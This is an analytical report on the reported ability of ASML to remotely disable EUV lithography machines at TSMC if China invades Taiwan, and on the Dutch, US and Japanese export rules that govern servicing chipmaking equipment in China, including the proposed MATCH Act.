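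Bloomberg reported less about TSMC's role than its headline suggests. It described an assurance from ASML but no comparable one from TSMC. It did mention that joint service contracts give customers such as TSMC access to their own machines' systems, which might be TSMC's "way" of disabling them. Bloomberg also noted that ASML says it cannot see its customers' proprietary data, but a vendor could shut off a machine remotely without reading the customer's recipes for making chips.

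This is fairly good evidence that ASML assured Dutch officials it could disable the machines, but weaker evidence that a working mechanism exists. The sources seem to have been passing on what ASML had told the government, and Bloomberg did not mention any test. ASML also had reason to sound reassuring because, according to a fuller reprint in the Bangkok Post, US officials had already asked it to cancel some planned shipments to China.

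### What the retellings added

Several outlets described the reported ability to disable the machines as an installed device. Data Center Dynamics wrote that ASML had reportedly "installed" a kill switch in a machine sold to TSMC, and TechRadar's *Taiwan chip companies can turn off manufacturing if Chinese troops show up* reported that both ASML and TSMC had installed fail-safes. Bloomberg had reported neither. An installed switch would be a special feature of TSMC's machines, whereas an ability to stop them might come from ordinary maintenance software that every EUV machine runs.

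Other retellings changed who had done what. Data Center Dynamics attributed the invasion simulations to ASML instead of the Dutch government. Heise's *In case China invades Taiwan* said ASML gave its assurance to the US government. NL Times (2024) added that TSMC had given the same assurances as ASML. The Asia Business Daily's *ASML to Remotely Halt Semiconductor Equipment if China Invades Taiwan* went furthest, presenting the story as an announcement by both companies, although neither would comment.

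Bloomberg's report described EUV machines in general, which sell for more than €200 million each. Techzine's *ASML chip machines can be remotely disabled* narrowed the claim to High-NA machines, the newest EUV model, which cost about €350 million each. The Bangkok Post's editors changed the opening of Bloomberg's report to say that "plans are in place" to disable the machines. That wording implies that someone had decided who would act and when, which Bloomberg's sources did not say.

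The Register noted that nobody had explained how ASML would disable equipment inside a Taiwanese factory. It understood Bloomberg to mean a software update applied during maintenance, and TNW's *Chip wars* (2024) also took software updates to be the method. This is a reasonable reading of "as part of that", but Bloomberg's sentence could also describe a direct command sent over a maintenance connection.

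Two days after the report, Taiwan's new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, commented on the record in response to a lawmaker's question about it. "It can be done," he said, according to Bloomberg News' *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024), because smart manufacturing technology can control and stop any machine linked online. His answer covered networked machines in every industry, so it adds little about whether TSMC's EUV machines accept commands from outside the fab.

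Luo Guozhao, founder of a Chinese technology company, reasoned similarly in *美媒:阿斯麦向荷兰政府保证,有能力远程瘫痪台积电位于台湾地区最先进的极紫外光刻机*, a report by Ni and Li for the state-run Global Times. He said that disabling a scanner remotely would not be hard, and that many machines have network functions for upgrades and fault diagnosis that someone could use for sabotage in an extreme case. He also said the industry knows this but keeps quiet because it looks bad. Xiang Ligang, an industry advocate, warned in the same report that such a threat would damage customers' trust in ASML. If they are right about the commercial harm, ASML would have kept silent whether or not the capability existed, so its refusal to comment is poor evidence either way.

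### Mark Liu's "non-operable" remark

Bloomberg ended its report by quoting Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, who had told CNN that nobody could control TSMC by force because a military invasion would leave its factory "non-operable". Bloomberg presented the remark as a hint that an invader would find the company's machines out of order.

CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022) broadcast the interview with Liu on 31 July 2022, and the Taipei Times (2022) covered it two days later. The interview aired nearly 22 months before Bloomberg's report, while Taiwan was waiting to see whether Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, would visit. The Taipei Times reprint wrongly dates it to September 2023, and the Bangkok Post also wrongly gives September.

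Bloomberg also left out Liu's reasons. He said the factory was too sophisticated to run without constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States, which supply materials, chemicals, spare parts and "engineering software diagnosis". (In CNN's rush transcript, the factory depends on a real-time "correction" with the outside world; Data Center Dynamics has "connection", which makes more sense.) He did not mention a switch. Of the things he listed, remote diagnosis is the closest to one, but losing it would only slow repairs.

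Liu was answering Fareed Zakaria, who had asked whether Beijing might want total control of such a valuable company, and he had an interest in making TSMC sound useless to an invader. But the dependence he described is real. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that all fabs in Taiwan need regular deliveries of spare parts, gases and chemicals from abroad. Of five main TSMC suppliers that Fortune examined, only ASML mentioned "scenario planning" for geopolitical risks in its financial statements, and it would not elaborate. ASML was therefore considering such risks before Bloomberg's report, but no public evidence connects that planning to a shutdown.

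### Four ways a machine could be disabled

Bloomberg's wording fits several arrangements, which have different practical consequences. Disconnecting a machine from outside networks would protect it from a remote command, but would make it stop working if it ran on a licence that needed regular renewal.

| Method | Connection it needs | Could isolating the machine block it? | Could it be reversed? |
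|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown command | A working link when someone gives the order | Yes, if the owner disconnects it first | Probably, by whoever can unlock the machine |
| Software or licence that lapses | None to stop the machine, but regular renewal to keep it running | No, isolation would prevent renewal | Yes, by renewing it |
| Refusal of a needed restart or calibration | None to stop the machine, but the vendor's help to start it again | No | Yes, once the vendor helps |
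| Withdrawal of parts and staff | None | No, though spare parts would delay the effect | Yes, but more slowly as faults build up |

**A shutdown command** is the most natural meaning of "remotely force a shut-off". Unlike a Chinese fab, TSMC has little reason to disconnect its machines from ASML, so they may well be connected when a crisis begins. An invader could not prevent the shutdown by disconnecting the machines after the command had arrived.

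ASML would presumably keep a way to unlock a machine, since otherwise a mistaken order to disable it could ruin equipment worth more than €200 million. An occupier might try to bypass the lock, but even if it succeeded, it would have to run the machine without ASML's parts or specialists.

The Register understood the claim to mean an update that disables the machine. This would work in much the same way but need more preparation, because somebody would have to deliver and install the update before losing access to the fab. If installation normally requires an engineer beside the machine, the shutdown would be remote only in a loose sense.

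An EUV machine could also be designed to stop when its licence isn't renewed, so nobody would have to send a command during an invasion. But TSMC would then risk having a broken connection or a contract dispute halt its most valuable production. No public evidence shows that ASML's EUV machines depend on such a licence, and Bloomberg's phrase "force a shut-off" suggests a deliberate act.

Refusing a restart or calibration would take effect only after a machine had stopped for another reason. In peacetime, that might not happen for weeks. In a war, a power cut could stop every scanner in a fab at once, and each would need to recover its vacuum, light source and alignment before it could print again. It is not publicly known whether TSMC can do all of this without ASML. Its joint service contract covers routine maintenance, which may or may not include recovery from a complete loss of power.

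Withdrawing parts and staff is by far the best-supported way to disable the machines. Based on 2019 figures for droplet generators, half the EUV machines in a fab with no spares would stop within two to three weeks. Newer generators probably last longer, and TSMC surely keeps some spares, so "quickly stop working" probably means weeks or a few months. That may be soon enough to deny an occupier a lasting supply of advanced chips, but not to stop production before troops reach the fab.

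These methods can also be combined. A command could stop the machines on the first day, and restarting them would be much harder without parts and specialists. This combination would fit Bloomberg's account best, because its sources mentioned both the shut-off and the need for spare parts.

### Whether it would work during an invasion

A shutdown command from the Netherlands would probably have to travel through the undersea cables that carry most of Taiwan's international data, and China could cut them before or during a landing. Satellite links might replace some of the lost capacity, but a fab would have to arrange in advance for its machines to use them. A command from abroad is therefore most reliable before the fighting starts, when governments are least certain that an invasion is coming.

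TSMC could avoid this problem by giving the order itself, because its staff are on site and its internal network doesn't depend on a cable to Europe. Its staff could also shut down a scanner normally, without a kill switch, but an occupier with the right people could restart it. ASML's contribution might be a lock that TSMC's staff could apply but an occupier couldn't remove. This is speculation, but it would explain why Bloomberg described the capability as belonging to both companies.

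#### The engineers

*ASML*, an article on the electronics industry news site Evertiq, questioned whether anyone would need a switch to disable EUV machines in Taiwan. It argued that the machines need many technicians to keep running, and that those technicians would be unlikely to stay during an invasion.

Some of the engineers who can service the machines might remain in Taiwan. A blockade or a closed airport could trap them, and those who live there might stay with their families. TSMC's own technicians have also learned part of the work. An occupier could offer all of them money or threaten them, but they couldn't supply a new droplet generator or the help of ASML's specialists in other countries. A shortage of parts is therefore a more dependable obstacle than a shortage of skilled people.

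#### Who gives the order, and when

Bloomberg did not report who would decide to use the shut-off. ASML would be disabling machines owned by TSMC, its biggest EUV customer, and would presumably want TSMC's consent or an instruction from the Dutch government. By giving that instruction, the Dutch government would be ordering a halt to much of the world's supply of AI processors. Kevin Zhang, a senior vice president at TSMC, said in May 2024 that the company was making 99% of the world's AI accelerators. Taiwan's government might prefer to keep its most important industry running as long as possible, while US officials might worry more about the fabs falling into Chinese hands.

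These parties could easily disagree about when to act. China escalated military exercises around Taiwan on the day Wu answered the question in parliament. Exercises can look like preparation for an attack, and a blockade may or may not lead to a landing. Waiting for troops to come ashore would make the decision easier, but the remote connection might no longer work by then.

Disabling the machines on a false alarm would be expensive. Suppose TSMC had 100 EUV machines in Taiwan and each cost €1,000 a minute while idle, a figure below ASML's estimate. Stopping them all would cost €144 million a day, or about €1 billion a week, not counting the time needed to return them to full accuracy or the losses of customers waiting for chips. A shutdown that ASML could reverse within hours would cost far less than one that took weeks to undo, so decision-makers would be more willing to use it early. But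 a reversible shutdown would also leave an occupier with machines in good condition.

A lapsing licence would remove the need for a decision, but someone would have to choose its length beforehand. A 30-day licence could give an occupier nearly a month of production, while a one-day licence would stop TSMC's EUV production in peacetime if an earthquake or a damaged cable broke the connection for more than a day. These drawbacks are another reason to doubt that TSMC agreed to such a licence.

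#### What an occupier would still have

The reported shut-off covers only EUV machines. An occupier would still hold TSMC's DUV scanners and its deposition, etching and measuring machines, which could in principle produce fairly advanced processors using multiple patterning. In practice, as Liu pointed out, production would also require foreign parts, chemicals and gases, but existing stocks of these supplies would not run out as soon as the EUV machines were disabled.

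A software lock on EUV machines would not protect TSMC's finished chips, partly processed wafers, masks, or manufacturing records. It also wouldn't stop anyone from taking a machine apart and studying it. Tom's Hardware considers it impossible to reverse-engineer an EUV machine from its components. Even if that is right, a complete scanner might help engineers who already understood much of the technology, and China has some. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team of former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine there. Remote disabling could prevent an occupier from producing chips immediately, but denying it the technology would require removing or destroying the equipment.

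### The 2026 dispute over an EUV machine in China

ASML's ability to keep track of its machines became a public issue in June 2026. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had told ASML's senior executives in a series of meetings that the US government believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. Anonymous US officials also told Bloomberg they had information that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment, including systems used to transport the machines. They refused to show Bloomberg any evidence, saying it was too sensitive.

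ASML replied that it had never shipped an EUV machine to China, nor any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, Reuters). Taken alone, this denial covers only ASML's own shipments. It does not rule out that a customer or middleman could have moved a machine to China, or that general-purpose parts could have reached the country.

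ASML also argues that its EUV machines would be hard to divert. Each weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing, and ASML builds few of them. Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* describes an internal ASML presentation that Bloomberg had learned of. The presentation listed 314 EUV machines in operation worldwide and 26 retired, none of them in China. According to the presentation, the machines communicate continuously with ASML, which can detect interruptions and unusual activity, and customers can't dismantle, move and reinstall one without ASML's help.

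ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had made a similar claim the month before in an interview with TechCrunch, which also appears in AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet*. He said that every machine ASML had shipped either was in use and tracked or had been dismantled and returned.

These arguments are strong for a complete, working machine. One of a handful of chipmakers would have had to take a scanner out of production, stop its communication with ASML, and have it dismantled and flown out on several planes. Somebody in China would then have had to rebuild it and find a steady supply of parts. Any of these steps might have alerted ASML. The arguments are weaker for retired machines, which no longer send data, and for separate parts, which ASML would have to track through its own records.

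US officials may nevertheless have had real information that they misread. The Chinese prototype that Reuters described could explain reports of an EUV machine in China even if no ASML machine had gone missing, though no public evidence connects it to Lutnick's claim. The Dutch government seems not to have been persuaded. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' internal briefing of 3 July, *Vragen aan R over het bericht dat de Verenigde Staten ASML beschuldigen* (2026), called the reports rumours. A week later the trade minister told parliament that there was no cause for enforcement action at that time. In *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, Sjoerdsma (2026) would not say whether the United States had shared evidence, because the government does not publicly discuss its contacts with companies or other countries. The same policy would prevent it from confirming the assurance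 that ASML reportedly gave in 2024.

The dispute makes one part of the Taiwan story more credible. If EUV machines communicate continuously with ASML, a connection that could carry a shutdown command may already exist. But the reported presentation described monitoring the machines, not controlling them. None of ASML's reported arguments relied on an ability to switch off a stolen machine, although that would have been a strong answer to Lutnick. ASML may have avoided this argument for fear of alarming its customers, or it may not have that ability.

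Monitoring would also be less useful in Taiwan during a war than in a peacetime smuggling case. If a scanner in a Taiwanese fab stopped sending data, ASML would know its last working location but not whether TSMC had shut it down, the power had failed, or an occupier had disconnected it from the network and kept it running.

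## Dutch and US rules on servicing machines in China

The Dutch and US governments both control the servicing of machines in China through export licences. The Dutch government decides each application separately, and ASML still services machines in China. The US government by default refuses applications for Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced-node chips, and it restricts the work of American companies as well as their goods.

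### Which machines the Dutch rule covers

Since 1 September 2023, companies have needed a licence from the Dutch trade minister to export advanced chipmaking equipment from the Netherlands. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), covers machines, specially designed parts and accessories, software and technology, so servicing came under control at the same time as sales.

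The order selects DUV scanners partly by the finest feature they can print, rather than by model name. This is calculated using the Rayleigh criterion with k₁ set at 0.25, and the limit is 45 nanometres. An immersion machine, with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.35, qualifies because the result is 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or 36 nanometres. A dry DUV machine has a numerical aperture of about 0.93, which gives 52 nanometres, so it is above the limit.

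The rules also set a limit on "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how precisely a scanner places a new pattern over one it printed earlier on the same wafer. In 2023 the limit was 1.50 nanometres, which covered ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion models but not the older NXT:1970i and 1980i, which Chinese fabs were also buying.

Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2024) added the two older models to the Dutch export licence requirement from 7 September 2024. According to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024), the company would now apply for these licences to the Dutch government instead of the US government. US rules had covered scanners bound for advanced Chinese fabs if they contained any American content, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Dutch extension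 therefore tightened Dutch law and returned the licensing decision from Washington to the Dutch government. ASML called it a technical change and expected no effect on its finances.

Another extension, Staatscourant's *Wijziging van de Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2025), took effect on 1 April 2025 and added more measuring and inspection equipment. In November 2025 the European Union added many of these products to its list of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses). The Dutch government moved the newer immersion scanners to the EU list and kept the older ones under its national order, as Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) sets out.

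| ASML machine | Alignment test | Licence needed under these rules since | Legal basis now |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | None | Before 2023 | EU list |
| NXT:2000i and later immersion | 1.50 nm or better | 1 September 2023 | EU list |
| NXT:1970i and 1980i immersion | Above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm | 7 September 2024 | Dutch order |
| Dry DUV | Fails the 45 nm test | Not listed | None |

The Dutch order now also covers equipment designed to make a listed immersion scanner process at least 1% more wafers an hour, so ASML needs a licence for even small upgrades of this kind. The order also lists several deposition machines, including some that lay down molybdenum or ruthenium one atomic layer at a time, so it affects ASM International too.

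### Parts, software and labour

In October 2024 Reinette Klever, then the Dutch trade minister, said that under the order the government controls servicing by controlling exports of specially designed parts, software and technology. Her reply to written questions from the lower house of parliament appears in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt) aan de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel* (2024). The foreign ministry had already confirmed that these controls apply to machines sold before the rule existed, according to *ASML needs licence to service some equipment in China, Dutch government says* (2024), a Reuters report carried by the American transport journal AJOT.

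The order controls "technology", meaning the technical information needed to develop, produce or use a listed machine. EU law defines "use" to include installation, maintenance and repair, and it counts sending technology abroad electronically as an export. ASML's specialists in Veldhoven therefore need a licence to email a controlled repair procedure to a Chinese fab, just as they would to ship a controlled part.

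The EU list's general notes, which the Dutch order adopts, exempt from licensing the minimum technology needed to install, run or repair a machine whose export the government has authorised. It is unclear how much servicing this covers, especially for machines that ASML sold before they needed a licence.

Ordinary parts also need no licence. The Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur (2025) asked ASML about five shipments to Chinese customers that its research had linked to the defence industry. ASML replied that the shipments contained older, generic parts and materials that needed no licence, but it would not discuss the customers. A fab that could not get a scanner's specially designed control board may therefore still get a standard cable or seal.

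The largest omission from the Dutch orders is labour, since they restrict what leaves the Netherlands but not the work ASML engineers do in China. EU law lets a government require a licence for technical assistance when it tells a company that the work may support weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, but this is not a general rule for repairs. If a repair needs only local staff, generic parts and knowledge already in China, ASML can probably do it without the Dutch government's permission.

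A part already in a Chinese depot has also left the Netherlands, so moving it to a fab is not a new Dutch export. The government can address this before the part leaves the Netherlands, because a licence applicant has to name the end user and the minister can attach conditions to the licence.

### Licences granted, refused and withdrawn

Most of what is known about ASML's licences comes from ASML and the press. In 2023 the Dutch government expected the affected companies to make 24 licence applications between them at first, and about 20 a year after that. ASML ships far more than 20 parts a year to China, so one licence must cover many deliveries, and losing it could interrupt a lot of work.

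ASML told Chinese customers not to expect export licences for its most advanced immersion machines from 1 January 2024. The Dutch government stopped some deliveries before that date by partly revoking a licence for 2023 shipments of the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

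That precedent matters for servicing because the 2023 order lets the minister withdraw a licence on grounds of foreign or security policy, even if the company has done nothing wrong. EU law gives national authorities a similar power. The Dutch government could therefore stop most licensed parts and software from leaving for China without a new law.

In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China as Dutch government gives in* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch government would not renew ASML's licences to maintain and supply parts for its best immersion machines in China when they expired at the end of the year. The following month, the foreign ministry indicated that it was not planning extra servicing restrictions. Klever told parliament only that requiring a licence did not mean refusing one.

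The public record doesn't show what happened to those licences. *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (van Gerven, 2026) reported in April 2026 that the Dutch government still allowed servicing and repair in China, so a general refusal seems unlikely. The government may still have refused licences for particular fabs or parts.

ASML's *2025 Annual Report* confirms that export rules have restricted some of the services the company can supply, but does not name customers or count refusals. It puts China's share of total sales in 2025 at 29.1%, so the often-quoted 33% must be China's share of machine sales.

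China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's €32.7 billion in total sales in 2025, or about €9.5 billion, and 33% of its €24.5 billion in machine sales, or about €8.1 billion. That leaves about €1.4 billion from service and upgrades in China, a little above the usual estimate of $1–1.5 billion. ASML was therefore still running a large service business there, though the sum includes work on older machines that no export rule restricts.

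### US limits on American people and companies

The United States went further in October 2022, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, began requiring licences for support that "US persons" gave to advanced fabs in China. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under US law. The rule applied even to entirely foreign machines and parts, so that an American engineer could not avoid the controls by working on Dutch or Japanese equipment.

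ArentFox Schiff's *Prohibited US Person Activities* (2022), a law firm's summary, gives the original thresholds for an advanced fab:

- processors and other logic chips with non-planar transistors, or made at 16/14 nanometres or below
- flash memory with 128 or more layers
- DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated lines) of 18 nanometres or less

The bureau has since replaced the DRAM test with measures such as cell size and density. The rules apply to the building where production takes place, so a vendor may be able to service an old line in one building but not a newer line in the building next door.

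American vendors pulled their engineers out of the affected fabs within days, and ASML told its American staff to stop supporting Chinese customers. The bureau narrowed the rule a year later. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* now exempts individuals who work for a company based in the United States or in one of the friendly countries on two US lists, unless Chinese owners control the company. The Netherlands and Japan are on the lists. An American employee of ASML may therefore repair a Dutch scanner at SMIC without a US licence.

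The exemption covers individuals but not companies, so it does not help Applied Materials, which is itself a US person. ASML's American subsidiaries are US persons too, and technical information sent from the United States is a US export. ASML's DUV support centre in Arizona would therefore probably need a US licence to help an advanced SMIC fab, although ASML staff in Veldhoven would not.

When a company does apply for a licence, the bureau starts from a presumption of denial, meaning that it refuses unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. It considers the customer, the level of technology and any existing contract. The regulation allows a more open, case-by-case review where an uncontrolled foreign product does the same job. An American vendor might argue that it should be allowed to supply a fab because a Japanese or Dutch rival is free to do so. The bureau keeps individual licence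 decisions confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether this argument has worked.

### US limits on goods

A separate rule covers parts and equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Supercomputer," "advanced-node integrated circuits," and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence for any item under US jurisdiction that the exporter knows will help to make chips at an advanced fab in China. Even a valve that could go to an ordinary Chinese factory without a licence needs one if it is going to an advanced fab.

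Exporters still need a licence for specialised chipmaking equipment and software when they don't know whether a fab makes advanced chips. This stops vendors from avoiding the rule by not asking what a fab makes. It may also make them cautious about supplying fabs that are allowed to receive their goods.

The rule also makes it harder for China to replace the parts it can't import. Exporters need a licence to send listed American goods to a Chinese company that will use them to make chipmaking equipment or components. A temporary general licence from the bureau covers some less sensitive parts made in China under the direction of American or allied companies. Applied Materials can therefore keep buying some ordinary parts from Chinese workshops, but a Chinese toolmaker that copies an Applied part independently may not be able to legally buy American inputs for it.

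US rules can also cover goods made in other countries. For China, a foreign product generally comes under US jurisdiction if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with US technology or software, even if they contain no American parts.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (December 2024) extended this rule with two additions. One covers certain advanced machines going anywhere in China. The other covers a broader range of equipment going to selected Chinese companies, which are marked "footnote 5" on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Almost every modern chipmaking machine contains a chip made with American technology, so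 the two additions could in principle have covered most of what ASML and Tokyo Electron sell to advanced Chinese fabs.

The bureau exempted goods shipped from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from its licence requirement. The exemption depends on where the goods are shipped from, not where the vendor is based. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore are not exempt. ASML has factories in South Korea and Taiwan, so a part it sent from there to SMIC might need a US licence even though the same part sent from Veldhoven would not. The bureau could remove a country from the list by amending its own regulations, without asking Congress.

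ChinaTalk reported in 2026 that the bureau had not substantially updated its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment since then. But it had changed how it treats foreign-owned fabs in China.

### Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China

Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian, and TSMC makes 16-nanometre chips in Nanjing. These fabs are advanced enough for the US rule on goods to apply. But South Korea and Taiwan are on the lists of friendly countries, so under the regulation officials are to presume approval for these companies' applications.

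In 2022, the US limits on work by US persons covered any advanced fab in China. They now cover only those whose owner is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. American engineers may therefore service machines at Samsung's Xi'an fab, though the parts they bring still need authorisation.

Until the end of 2025, Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC could import US-controlled equipment without individual licences under a scheme for "validated end-users". The US government then withdrew that status and said it would license what their existing fabs needed to keep running, but not expansion or technical upgrades. The three companies received annual licences for 2026. Their supply of American parts now depends on an annual decision by US officials, which gives the US government some leverage over allied companies as well as Chinese ones.

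Dutch law requires ASML to get a licence to export a controlled part regardless of who owns the machine, whether SMIC in Shanghai, Samsung in Xi'an or TSMC in Taiwan. The government can consider the end user when it decides on the licence.

### Japan's position

In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences to export 23 types of advanced chipmaking equipment, including certain etching, deposition and lithography machines. Exporters need individual licences for China, although the rule doesn't name it. Unlike the United States, Japan has not restricted its citizens' work at advanced Chinese fabs. According to ChinaTalk, Tokyo Electron still services machines there, including types that it might no longer be allowed to sell.

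### One broken part in an SMIC fab

Suppose a control board fails in the robot arm that moves wafers through a machine at an SMIC fab making 7-nanometre chips. The vendor designed the board specially for that machine. The rules that apply depend on whether the machine is an ASML NXT:1980i scanner, an Applied Materials deposition machine or a Tokyo Electron etching machine.

| Machine | Licence for the part | Licence for the vendor's engineer | Likely result |
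|---|---|---|---|
| ASML scanner | Dutch, if shipped from the Netherlands; US, if made in America | None for ASML's local staff | Repair possible if The Hague agrees |
| Applied Materials deposition machine | US, with a presumption of denial | US, with a presumption of denial | Vendor can't normally repair it |
| Tokyo Electron etching machine | Japanese, if the part is on Japan's list; US, if made in America | None for Tokyo Electron's local staff | Repair possible if Tokyo agrees or no licence is needed |

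ASML would first check whether an existing Dutch licence covers the board and the fab. If not, it would apply to Dutch customs for one, naming SMIC as the end user, and officials would assess the risk of unwanted use. An ASML engineer in China could fit the board when it arrived. Any new software the board needed would also have to be licensed.

A Dutch licence is not always enough to keep a Dutch scanner running, because some replacement parts come from the United States. The scanner's excimer laser, for example, may have come from Cymer in San Diego. A laser module shipped from there needs a US licence, which the Bureau of Industry and Security would presumably refuse. Gigaphoton's Japanese modules could avoid the US licence requirement if they contained little American content and were compatible with the scanner.

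Applied Materials is far more restricted, because SMIC has been on the Entity List since 2020 and the fab's advanced production also triggers the end-use rule. Even if a board were foreign-made and outside US jurisdiction, the limits on US persons would still apply to Applied if it tried to send one. Having its Chinese subsidiary do the work wouldn't help much, because the part and the repair manual would normally remain under US control and the American parent could not authorise delivery of a foreign substitute. SMIC would have to use its own technicians or an outside contractor, with a board from stock, from another machine or from a Chinese supplier.

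For the etching machine, Tokyo Electron would need to check whether Japan controls exports of the board and the technical information for the repair. Its engineers in China could then do the work. The exemption in the foreign direct product rule covers a part shipped from Japan, but a US-made radio-frequency generator for the same machine would face the same US restrictions as Cymer's laser.

All this assumes that the fab makes advanced-node chips. Applied could often do the repair at a Chinese fab that makes only older-node chips and is not on the Entity List. American vendors still do business in China. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together had $19 billion of revenue there in 2025.

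### The gap between American and allied rules

American restrictions alone can stop production if a fab can't maintain or replace its American machines. But SMIC can still get vendor support for its immersion scanners, which would be the hardest machines for it to replace. It can also sometimes replace an American machine with one that Tokyo Electron still supports.

In March 2024 Alan Estevez, who then ran the US Bureau of Industry and Security, said the bureau was pressing allies to stop servicing certain advanced machines, even under contracts that predated the latest US controls, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). When a reporter asked whether countries such as the Netherlands had the legal authority to do this, he said the governments were still working through the question.

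The Dutch government can already restrict the supply of parts and software by refusing new export licences and withdrawing old ones. Stopping ASML's employees in China from doing repairs that involve no controlled export would be harder, and might need a new rule on technical assistance. The government could still do serious damage with its existing powers over parts and specialist knowledge, but it has chosen not to use them for a general cut-off.

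Dutch and US rules both require licences for controlled parts, but American officials start by presuming they will refuse, and US law covers the engineer's work as well as the part. ChinaTalk describes American toolmakers as "prohibited" from servicing advanced Chinese fabs while their allied rivals earn money there, which is roughly right in practice but overstates the legal difference.

### The reasons governments give

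The US government bases its controls on China's military modernisation, including weapons of mass destruction, and on human rights abuses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) also cites "military-civil fusion", China's policy of drawing on civilian industry for its armed forces. On this view, a fab's civilian customers don't prove that its chips won't reach the military, so the controls apply to everything the fab uses.

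The Dutch government also cites military uses. In its 2023 order, it argues that advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to weapons, and that the Netherlands' exceptional position in the industry justifies checking who will use the equipment and for what. But the government wants to interfere as little as possible with other trade. In May 2026 trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma called this approach "surgical" (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, 2026). He said that EU law requires a country-neutral policy in which officials judge each application on its merits, and that each country should decide its own controls.

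Japan likewise says that its controls are meant to keep technology out of military use and are not aimed at one country.

Case-by-case review makes good sense for a new machine going to a fab with a clear civilian purpose, but it works less well for a spare part going to an advanced SMIC fab. A repaired scanner can print both phone chips and military chips, and a Dutch official has no practical way of checking which ones it prints. Officials can use the review to keep parts away from particular fabs, but they can't use it to limit a repaired scanner to civilian chips.

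Commercial interests affect both sides too. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in September 2024 that economic motives were playing a growing part in US demands. Laurens Dassen, the Dutch MP who questioned Klever, contended that American companies kept selling advanced etching technology to China after Washington pressed the Dutch to block EUV, and that the US restricted the etching technology in October 2022 only after Dutch companies complained. Klever would not discuss talks with other governments, and neither confirmed nor denied this.

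American toolmakers now make a similar complaint about ASML and Tokyo Electron, and some members of Congress want to extend the US servicing restrictions to those two companies by law. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament on 26 November 2026 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

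## The US bill to restrict servicing by Dutch and Japanese firms

Sjoerdsma was objecting to the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware). The bill would set a deadline for the Netherlands and Japan to adopt US-style controls on chipmaking equipment in China, including controls on servicing. If either country missed the deadline, the US Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on that country's vendors. Congress has not yet passed the bill, but in early December 2026 a softened version was about to be added to the annual defence bill.

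### Which work and which fabs the bill covers

Every published version of the bill defines servicing in the same words. The definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), a draft from late March, covers both on-site and remote work, including installation, calibration, repair, diagnosis, firmware updates, training, troubleshooting, adjustments to a fab's process and the sharing of good maintenance practice. Under this definition, an ASML engineer in Shanghai who recalibrated a scanner using only tools and knowledge already in China would be servicing it. Dutch rules don't control such labour, so the bill would close a gap.

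The original House bill would restrict servicing in two overlapping ways. One applies to "chokepoint" machines, which China and a few other "countries of concern" can't make in high volume and to a comparable standard. Nobody could service these machines anywhere in China without a licence, which officials would normally refuse. The bill puts all immersion DUV scanners in this group, however precisely they align, along with some specialised etching and deposition machines. The restriction would apply even to scanners in fabs that make only older chips.

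The other restriction applies to all equipment within US reach, including ordinary machines, at a list of "covered facilities". These include any fab in China that makes advanced-node chips. The House draft also names Huawei and Hua Hong, covers SMIC, CXMT and YMTC by reference to an earlier law, and adds every Chinese company that makes chipmaking machines. ASML could not, for instance, repair a scanner at a Chinese company trying to build its own scanners.

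Both restrictions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as Samsung's in Xi'an. The House draft would not exempt an advanced fab that Samsung built there later.

The bill's list of covered facilities includes any facility that "is or ever has been" owned by the listed companies or "manufacturing at the direction of" them, and this part of the list does not require the facility to be in China. Read literally, it might cover TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, which made Huawei's processors until 2020. The sponsors very probably did not intend that, and later House versions dropped the wording.

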